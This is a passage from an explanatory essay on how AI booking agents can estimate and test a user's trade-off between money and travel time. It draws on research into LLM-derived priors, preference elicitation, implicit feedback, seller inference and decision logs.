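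One version of their method has a language model turn the description into weights. The program finds the best flight under those weights, and the model then criticises that choice and revises the weights. How well this can work depends on what the person wants. Randomly drawn sets of weights led to a flight on the ranked list 34% of the time for a professor's trip from Ithaca to Reston, but only 0.25% of the time for a student's trip from Chicago to New York. The student's description set a $400 limit and ruled out Friday departures before 12:30 p.m. Weights are bad at expressing limits, because under any reasonable price weight a $401 ticket is barely worse than a $399 one.

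The weights method improved markedly when similar limits were removed from the description of the headphones. Another version, in which the model picks winners from small batches of options and then chooses among the winners, did about equally well with and without the limits. It seems sensible for an agent to take limits from the user's words and estimate the rate of exchange between money and time from the user's choices.

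### A first guess from a language model

A new user has made no choices for the agent to learn from. In October 2026, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, proposed filling the gap with a language model's guess, in three steps:

1. Describe the choice and whatever the agent knows about the user, such as "a commuter in her forties who travels second class". Ask the model how much this person would pay to save an hour.
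2. Convert the answer into weights. If the price weight is 0.02 and the model answers $45, the time weight is 0.9.
3. Treat these weights as the centre of a range of possibilities, and apply Bayesian updating each time the user makes a choice.

The width of the range affects how much the user's purchases can correct the model's answer. Suppose the model estimates $45 for the user whose hour is worth $30, and the agent treats that estimate as having a standard deviation of $15. After 40 purchases that point to $30, the combined estimate is about $32. With a standard deviation 16 times smaller, the same purchases would leave the estimate at almost $45, and the agent would keep booking flight B ($420, 7 hours) over flight A ($300, 10 hours). When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model how uncertain it was, they had to make its ranges about 16 times wider before the method learned properly, so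 they ignored its stated uncertainty and used one fixed width throughout.

They tested the method on seven sets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's choices, it was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a starting estimate with every weight centred on zero. The 40-point gain was in predicting how London travellers would make everyday trips, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 61.9%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the starting estimate did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 25%. A model fitted to other Londoners' trips scored 78.3%.

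Arcanjo and colleagues compared the guess with models fitted to surveys of different sizes. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, the guess did as well as a model fitted to roughly 6 to 40 users. On plain accuracy, it matched a model fitted to at most about six users, except for beer. On three of the seven datasets, the guess was no longer more accurate than the uninformed start after the user had made a single choice. The method is useful for the first customers of a new service, but a company that has already surveyed a few dozen people probably doesn't need it.

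Most of the benefit came from the model's general knowledge of the task. Details about the person added little on most datasets, and for credit cards they reduced accuracy from 65.9% to 62.7%. Like the FAA's average figure, the guess therefore owes little of its accuracy to information about the individual user.

Updating an explicit estimate was also up to 18 points more accurate than giving the language model the user's past choices and asking for predictions. Ellis and Huang found no such gap. Claude was 74% accurate, about the same as the 75% for a standard economic model fitted to the same choices. The results may differ because Arcanjo and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-32B.

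### When the numbers contradict each other

A guess is harder to trust if it depends on how the agent asks for it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user and asked for the same information in two ways. They asked how much the user would pay for an item, and how far the price of one offer would have to change before the user was indifferent between it and another.

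Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $500 for flight A and $590 for flight B. B is then worth $90 more but costs $120 more, so its price would have to fall by $30 for the user to find the two flights equally good. If the model gave $640 for B and still answered that the price would have to fall by $30, its answers would be inconsistent. The maximum prices would imply that an hour is worth $46.67, and an agent relying on them would book B. The $30 price cut would imply that an hour is worth $30, and an agent relying on that would book A.

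Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation explains little of what they found. No single utility function could reproduce any model's answers across the whole test, even when each flight, hotel and apartment could be assigned any value. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options.

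The contradictions were much larger for hotels than for flights. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was $8 to $18 for flights, or 2% to 5% of the price, and 19% to 45% for hotels. An $18 error on a flight that saves three hours changes the estimated value of time by $6 an hour. That would raise a $30 estimate to $36, and the agent would still choose flight A. The hotel figures are too inconsistent to use this way.

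People also contradict themselves when researchers ask about money in different ways, but Ford and colleagues didn't test any people. Their result doesn't rule out Agentic-Priors, but it is a reason to keep the starting range wide, because the language model's answer might have been quite different with another wording and the user's choices have to be able to correct it.

### Which question to ask

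An agent that asks for a choice can decide which options to show. Suppose it knows only that an hour is worth between $0 and $60 to the user, with every value equally likely. It could show flights A and B with B's price changed to $390, so that B costs $90 more and saves three hours. The break-even value is then $30 an hour, and if the user makes no mistakes, either answer halves the range. With B at $450, the break-even value would be $50 an hour. The user would probably choose A, and the range would shrink only to about $43 on average. Five questions that each halved the range would narrow it to less than $2.

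*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) applies the same idea to options with many attributes, using the answers so far to design each new pair. But users make mistakes, and an agent that discarded half the range after each answer could easily discard the user's true trade-off. The $30 user is indifferent at a break-even of $30, so their answer there would be random.

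The logit rule allows for this. Suppose the agent considers $10, $30 and $50 equally likely, with a price weight of 0.02, and the user chooses B at $390. The probability of $50 rises from 33% to 51%, that of $10 falls to 15%, and that of $30 doesn't change. If the user chooses a little carelessly, the agent can learn more from a pair with larger differences in price and time, even if the break-even is the same. For example, if the faster flight saved six hours for $180, choosing it would raise the probability of $50 to 61%.

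The agent should also consider whether the answer could change what it books. If an hour of the user's time is equally likely to be worth $30 or $50, booking either A or B at the original prices has a 50% chance of losing the user $30, an expected loss of $15. A question that settled which value is right would take a minute, which is worth less than a dollar to the user. If the possible values are instead $20 and $35, the agent should book A either way, and asking would help only with later trips.

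To account for later choices, *VISTA* (2026) picks the survey questions that should best predict a person's answers to other questions. It stops when the best remaining question would reveal much less than the first one did. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses a fixed number of questions and data from earlier users to infer which preferences go together. If people who pay for legroom also tend to pay for shorter layovers, the agent can learn about both from one answer.

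The agent can ask for more than choices between pairs. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines choices, direct questions about which attribute matters more, and free text. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights and updates the probability of each after every answer. It stores strict rules separately and uses them to eliminate options, which deals with limits like the student's $400. In tests on choosing investments, it gave better early recommendations than the alternatives, though mixing types of question made its later estimates less stable. The investors were simulated, so the tests don't show whether real people would put up with the questions or answer them carefully.

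### Corrections, returns and silence

Users' behaviour also provides evidence when nobody asks them anything. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes treating all such behaviour as a choice from a set of options that may never appear on a screen. A person who pushes a robot away, for example, chooses that over letting it continue. A user who cancels flight B and books flight A has chosen A and the trouble of changing over keeping B.

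That trouble affects what the analyst can infer. Suppose the agent books B, and the user could switch to A and recover the $120 difference but would pay $45 to avoid the hassle. Switching is worthwhile only if they value the three hours at less than $75, or $25 an hour. A user who switches therefore gives stronger evidence than one who simply chooses A over B. A user who says nothing may value an hour at anything above $25. The user who values an hour at $30 would keep B, even though they would have chosen A in the first place, and an analyst who counted their silence as a choice of B would put an hour at more than $40. If the user never opened the confirmation email, the analyst can infer nothing from their silence.

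Returning a product or cancelling a ticket is even harder to interpret when the user doesn't replace it. The price may have been too high, or the meeting may have moved. *LiveAsset* (2026) likewise notes that corrections to an agent's work can show that something is wrong without showing what the user wanted. A replacement isn't necessarily the user's ideal either. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes only that the corrected behaviour is better than what came before. It found that the timing of a correction helps predict later corrections, while what the person does next helps reveal their goal.

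A correction usually changes several things at once. If a user replaces flight B with the cheaper flight A, A may also leave later or belong to a different airline. In robotics, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed while a person moves objects around it, so that only the moved object can explain the change. A travel agent could similarly ask whether the user would have kept B at $380. If so, the user didn't reject B because of its departure time or airline.

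Without a check like this, more feedback can make the estimate worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that a robot learned more from demonstrations and comparisons together than from demonstrations alone. But when an existing method's model lacked one of the three features that mattered to 500 simulated people, its performance fell as they answered more comparisons. The method kept attributing their answers to the two features in its model. An agent that models only price and hours could make the same error with a user who is loyal to one airline.

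### Users who choose in order to teach

So far, the user has chosen a flight and the agent has learned from that choice as a side effect. A user who knows that the agent is learning may choose differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is.

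In their example, the person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would probably infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person made one of each, their own items would be worth 1.00, but the robot would infer that they had little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose 0.04 on their own items and gain 3.2 on the robot's. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) similarly found in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that, for people who are still learning what they like, the way of choosing that works best alone isn't always the one that works best with a robot's help.

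*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, 2024) reports that nearly half the participants in a study of music recommendations said they had changed their behaviour in everyday life to influence an algorithm. Some ignored things they liked, to avoid getting too much of the same later. A traveller might likewise turn down a faster flight that is worth its price, so that the agent doesn't start paying for speed every time.

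Such a choice misleads an agent that takes it literally. If B costs $384, the user who values an hour at $30 would be $6 better off with B than with A, but they might still choose A to protest against earlier bookings. The agent would then infer that they value an hour at less than $28. It could instead allow for the possibility that the user is trying to teach it, but then it might mistake an ordinary purchase for a lesson.

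Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied which of these errors is worse. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person, who isn't trying to teach, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal puts the chance that the grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain that it is forbidden, and may well be wrong.

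"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" compares a robot that takes people's choices literally with one that assumes people choose in order to teach it what they want. The paper proves that taking a teacher literally is never worse than mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher, provided that the teacher's efforts don't make a literal robot do worse. In data from 60 people, the literal robot did at least as well as the other even when participants were trying to teach, apparently because people differ in how much they adapt their behavior. A booking agent should therefore probably take choices at face value, and ask when one looks odd.

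### What the seller can learn

Everything that helps an agent understand its user could also help a seller. If an airline knew that this user valued an hour at $30, it could charge $389 for flight B. The user would still prefer B to A, but only by a dollar.

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a seller could get this kind of information from an agent's conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 played a shop assistant, a buyer's agent looking for headphones, and an observer who read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. In half of the 720 conversations, the agent had a description of the buyer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, but no budget. The researchers wrote the descriptions to suggest budgets from $50 to $500. In the other half, the agent had one of those budgets and an instruction to keep it secret.

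| What the buyer's agent had | Rise in the estimate per extra $1 the user would pay | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the user | $1.00 | $48 |
| Confidential budget | $0.21 | $92 |

The descriptions revealed far more than the secret budgets did. Removing the user's job, hobbies and finances from the transcripts afterwards only lowered the $1.00 to $0.93. The observer could still see which features the agent asked about and whether it hesitated over a $40 difference. An agent that shops faithfully for a student behaves like a student on a budget, so telling it to be discreet probably won't solve the problem.

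However, the observer recovered the amounts that the researchers had in mind, not any real person's willingness to pay. The same model played every part, so it may have been recognising its own stereotypes. For three descriptions all meant to suggest $300, the observer's average estimates were $290, $386 and $480. The shop assistant also didn't use the information to raise prices.

Alavi and Nozari propose three defences, none of which they tested. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request, the agent could present a different profile each time, or a service could pool many buyers so that sellers can't link a conversation to a person. All three give up some personalisation. For flights, it may be easier for the agent to download the whole list of fares and apply the $30 in private. The airline would still see the purchase, but could infer at most a limit on what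 an hour is worth to the user.

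## Checking an estimate before the agent acts on it

Suppose an agent estimates that a user values an hour at $44 when the true figure is $30, because the analyst mistook some of the agent's own bookings for the user's. The agent will still book the right flight most of the time. At either figure, a faster flight is the better choice if it costs less than $30 extra per hour saved, and the worse choice if it costs more than $44 extra. The agent chooses the wrong flight only when the extra cost per hour saved is between those two figures.

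Each mistake costs the user the difference between the break-even value and $30, multiplied by the hours saved. Suppose flight A costs $300 and takes 10 hours, while flight B costs $420 and takes 7 hours. The break-even value is $40 an hour, so the agent books B and the user loses 3 × $10, or $30. If the faster flight still saved three hours, the loss would be $3 at a break-even value of $31 and almost $42 at just under $44.

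### Why good predictions are weak evidence

Suppose the faster flight on every menu saves three hours, and the break-even values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The agent then books the wrong flight from 14% of menus, at an average cost of about $3 per trip. The error is even harder to notice when an analyst compares the agent's predictions with the user's own choices, because the user doesn't always pick the better flight. With the logit weights from the running example, the true $30 predicts 80% of the user's choices and the mistaken $44 predicts 77%, so an analyst who has tried only $44 has no reason to suspect a mistake.

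The damage also depends on the route. If airlines on the user's regular route charge between $35 and $42 for each hour saved, the agent will book the wrong flight every time.

Testing the estimate on more of the agent's own bookings is misleading. With a price weight of 0.02, an estimate of $44 implies that A is chosen over B about 44% of the time. If the agent keeps following the user half the time, its future bookings will show the same percentage, so the wrong estimate will pass the test.

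A more flexible model can make the problem harder to see. In *Alternative Graph Neural Networks*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) predicted transport choices in London and Chicago better with neural networks than with standard choice models. But such networks have many parameters. Villarraga and Daziano (2025) explain in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* that with only a few thousand observations, many parameter settings can fit the data equally well while implying different values of time, some of them implausible.

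In *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), a standard logit model of people's transport choices put the value of time at $12.64. A general-purpose neural network produced negative median values for both cars and public transport, implying that the typical traveller would pay for a longer journey. More structured networks gave reasonable medians.

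Transport researchers often skip this kind of check. *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation* (Parady, Ory and Walker, 2020) reviewed studies published between 2014 and 2018 and found that 92% reported how well the model fitted the data, but only 18.1% reported any validation. A better fit also doesn't guarantee better predictions later. In *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* (Dixit, Cats and colleagues, 2024), allowing for overlap between public transport routes made the model fit the original period better but did not clearly improve its predictions.

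### Menus that would expose the error

A useful test focuses on menus where the estimate could easily be wrong. The analyst doesn't know that the true figure is $30, but can offer menus with break-even values a little below and above the $44 estimate, such as $37 and $51. If $44 is right, the user should usually take the faster flight at $37 and the slower one at $51. A user whose time is worth $30 will usually take the slower flight both times.

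Because people choose inconsistently, one answer is weak evidence. Suppose the faster flight saves three hours and costs $111 more, a break-even of $37 an hour. A user who values an hour at $30 takes the slower flight 60% of the time, and one who values it at $44 does so 40% of the time. The analyst would need about 60 answers for the majority to identify the right figure 95% of the time. If the faster flight saves six hours and costs $222 more, the percentages are 70% and 30%, and about 15 answers are enough. The analyst should vary the flights a little so that the user doesn't just repeat the previous answer from memory.

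The test should also include trips that differ from those used to make the estimate. For example, a few menus for trips with hand luggage would show that the earlier estimate of $46.67 an hour was too high. The analyst overestimated because they didn't know about the $50 suitcase fee. If the user's answers change between work trips and holidays, the analyst may need a separate figure for each.

The user has to answer without the agent's help. The agent shouldn't recommend a flight, preselect one or decide which flights appear, because any of these could steer the user towards choices that fit its estimate. The analyst should also keep these answers out of the original estimate, or they will no longer provide an independent check.

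Even a perfect score can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse user, so the analyst still has to assume that the user would rather keep a dollar than lose it.

### What carries over to a new setting

Two 2026 studies of language models' own preferences show how much can change between settings. In the first, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another from illness. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility to each outcome, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing.

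Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three AI judges compared the work without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered.

| What changed in the prompt | How often the first version won | Model and task pairs with a clear improvement |
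|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Instruction to make a strong effort instead of none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, although the models could clearly produce better work and the judges could recognise it. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason first in the essay task. The models did respond to some consequences, since the prospect of funding something harmful made their work worse.

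These utilities predicted choices between outcomes very well but did not predict effort. A booking agent could similarly prefer the cheaper of two listed flights without searching any harder for a cheap flight that isn't listed. The study didn't test that or include the latest frontier models. Its results still suggest that anyone who wants to know how thoroughly an agent searches should measure its searches directly.

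In the second study, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) examined whether preferences carry over from one set of choices to another. They gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) ten established preference tests and five new ones, and had each model play three games with a scripted partner. In one game, each player received 10 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined.

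They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how it made decisions, including how far ahead it planned, how consistently it chose and whether it tended to repeat its choices.

With no instructions about what to value, the models weighted their partner's payoff about as heavily as their own in the preference tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because estimates from the preference tests were also too low for the models' own earnings in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan.

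In most comparisons, estimates from one game predicted the models' choices in the other games at least as accurately as a benchmark based on the assumption that the models would perfectly follow the preferences the researchers had told them to adopt. But the estimated preferences shifted between games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another, on a scale where 1 would be perfect compliance.

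Estimating preferences and mistakes together doesn't remove the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A low contribution could mean that a model gives no weight to its partner's interests or that it doesn't plan ahead. Abels and colleagues used a prior that favours careful decision-making, and they acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate these explanations. Their results are still a good reason to test a travel estimate with realistic flight listings, because answers to abstract questions about money and time may not carry over to choices between flights.

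### When a log can't answer the next question

Even an accurate log of bookings may not help with the next decision. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) describes two customers, one who wants quiet and one who wants to be near a meeting. Their agents book the same hotel because, at current prices, it is the best choice for both. If the booking platform then has to choose between investing in soundproofing and transport links, the identical bookings don't show which its customers would prefer.

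The same thing can happen with flights. A user who values an hour at $12 and one who values it at $30 should both choose flight A over flight B. If A sells out and flight C ($360, 10 hours) replaces it, the break-even value of an hour falls to $20, so the first user should choose C and the second B. An agent that has only seen its user book A, even many times, can't tell which of the two it is serving.

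Gupta works out when a log is enough to calculate the average benefit to customers of transport links over soundproofing. Suppose there are several types of customer, and the analyst knows how often each type's agent produces each kind of log entry, but not how many customers belong to each type. The analyst is guaranteed to be able to calculate this average from the log only if the entries can be scored so that each type's average score equals that type's benefit. The average score across the whole log is then the average benefit. In matrix terms, the vector of benefits must lie in the row space of the table of probabilities.

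Gupta's small numerical example fails this condition. In the hotel version, choosing transport links over soundproofing reduces value by 0.3 units for a customer who wants quiet and increases it by 0.5 for the other type. Both types produce one kind of log entry 80% of the time and another kind 20% of the time, so any scores for the entries would have the same average for both types. That average can't equal both −0.3 and 0.5. The true average benefit could therefore be anywhere between those two numbers, however many bookings the platform collects.

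If the platform had to decide anyway, choosing transport links could leave its customers worse off by up to 0.3 units each on average, and choosing soundproofing by up to 0.5. Choosing transport links with a probability of 62.5% would limit the worst-case expected loss to 0.1875 units, though Gupta doesn't recommend making real investments at random.

A more informative log would solve the problem. Suppose it also recorded whether the agent sorted hotels by noise or by distance, and agents sorted by noise 75% of the time for customers who want quiet and 25% of the time for the others. The analyst could score each noise search −0.7 and each distance search 0.9. The average score would then be exactly −0.3 for customers who want quiet and 0.5 for the others. If half the searches were by noise, the average would be 0.1, slightly in favour of transport links.

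Gupta tested how well such logs work by sending 4,800 requests to GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. The models chose travel options, cloud computing plans or workplace software for four types of invented customers. Gupta then tried to infer from the log which of two product investments would benefit the customers more, and calculated a range for the difference in benefit in each of 36 cases. All 36 ranges included zero, so Gupta could not determine which investment was better in any of the cases.

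The ranges were inconclusive mainly because they were very cautious, allowing for errors both in the log and in the analyst's knowledge of how each type behaves. The models' mistakes mattered less, since the ranges stayed inconclusive even for a program that always found the best option. GPT-5.4 Mini found it 73% of the time and GPT-5.4 Nano 56%. A simple best estimate would have picked the better investment in 30 of the 36 cases, although the analyst wouldn't have known which six were wrong.

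The models' prompts included each customer's priorities, but the log did not. In a follow-up, Gupta asked the models to report the customer's top priority and compared nine cases per model. The table shows how many cases each kind of record settled.

| What the record contained | Cases settled | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices | 0 of 9 | 0.087 |
| The customer's top priority, as reported by the model | 3 of 9 | 0.044 |
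| The customer's priorities, copied directly from the input | 7 of 9 | 0.023 |

Both models reported the top priority correctly every time, but the analyst had only a limited number of test reports, so mistakes could still appear later. Copying the priorities with ordinary code avoided that uncertainty and required no additional model calls.

The follow-up probably makes stated preferences look more useful than they would be with real users. The customers were synthetic, their priorities were correct by definition, and Gupta designed the follow-up after seeing the first results. Real people leave things out, as Ellis and Huang's participants did when they wrote their prompts.

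More data helps only if different types of customer leave different logs. In one of Gupta's simulations, only one log entry in 100 reflected the customer's type. An unlimited log would have revealed the type, but 5,120 entries weren't nearly enough. In the hotel example, both types leave the same log, so no number of entries would be enough to tell them apart.

### What to record

Gupta proposes a *decision receipt*, a short record that separately lists what the agent did, what the user said, what the agent inferred and what the user later confirmed. It also includes the version of the agent that made the choice. Gupta has tested only a small part of this idea, but the receipt addresses several of the mistakes described in earlier sections. A receipt for a flight might look like this.

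| What to record | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The menu, in the order shown | A first, B on the second page | Assuming the user rejected a flight they never saw |
| Who chose | The agent booked B and the user approved it | Treating the agent's default as the user's taste |
| What each of them knew | The agent had found A's $50 suitcase fee, but the user hadn't | Comparing the wrong prices |
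| What the user said | "Cheap, but no long layovers" | Losing a priority that the bookings don't show |
| What happened afterwards | The user opened the confirmation and kept B | Treating an unread email as consent |

The agent should clearly label its inferences as inferences. If it saves "time is worth $44 an hour" in the user's profile without saying where the figure came from, a later version of the agent may mistake it for something the user said. Sellers should not have access to the record, since they could use it to work out how much more they could charge.

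### When to ask

The agent should receive the estimate as a range, because a single figure doesn't show how uncertain it is. Suppose the user's own choices and the test menus leave a range of $25 to $50 an hour. The $40 break-even for A and B falls inside that range. Booking A could leave the user up to $30 worse off, if an hour is worth $50 to them, and booking B could leave them up to $45 worse off, if it is worth $25.

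*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a cautious rule. The system recommends the option with the smallest worst-case loss, here option A, and keeps asking questions until that loss is acceptable or asking more would burden the user too much.

An agent that looks only at the worst case can ask too many questions. If every value from $25 to $50 an hour is equally likely, B has a 40% chance of being better, and in those cases booking A costs the user $15 on average, so the expected loss is $6. Asking "Would you pay $120 to save three hours?" takes perhaps a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour, so the agent should ask. With a range of $25 to $41, the expected loss is about nine cents, so the agent should book A without asking.

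Whether the agent should ask the user depends on the amount at stake as well as the agent's confidence. Suppose the same user could pay $4 more for a bus that arrives six minutes earlier. The break-even is again $40 an hour and the agent is just as unsure, but the expected loss from taking the slower bus is 20 cents. An agent that asked whenever it was less than 90% confident would interrupt the user for both the flight and the bus.

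*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that compares the expected benefit of a question with the burden of asking it. In one task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier flight choices and could ask questions before predicting which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across this and other tasks, including shopping and medical diagnosis, the rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the agent's confidence was high enough.

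The rule depends on the accuracy of the agent's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues got from language models. In a test that combined guessing animals with diagnosing patients, when the penalty for asking was highest, the agent did worse than one that never asked questions. The range matters too, because one as cautious as Gupta's would include so many break-even values that an agent might ask about almost every trip.

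Letting the user correct a mistake sometimes takes less effort than asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares asking first with acting and waiting for a correction. In household tasks that it had to get right without corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task where users could correct the assistant afterwards, it often calculated that asking first would bring no benefit.

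Suppose switching from flight A to flight B after booking is only as bad for the user as losing $1. The expected cost of booking A then falls from $6 to about 39 cents, slightly less than the cost of asking the question. But the cost falls only if the user checks the booking, which may take as long as answering the question. The retirement plan data suggest that many people would keep whatever the agent chose.

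A booking agent could put all this into practice as follows:

1. Save the menu, who made the choice, what each party knew and what the user said, in the user's own words where possible.
2. Estimate a range for the value of time from the user's own choices and answers. Use the agent's bookings only after measuring and correcting for its own preferences.
3. Test the range on new menus that the user answers alone. If the answers don't fit, widen the range or estimate separate ranges for different kinds of trip.
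4. Calculate the break-even value for each booking from the full prices, including fees. If the whole range lies on one side of it, book the better flight.
5. If the range crosses the break-even, ask when the expected loss from booking now is greater than the cost of the question.

With a range of $25 to $50, the agent should ask about A and B if the user is travelling with hand luggage. If the user brings a suitcase and A charges $50 for it, the break-even drops to $23.33, which is below the range, so the agent can book B without asking.
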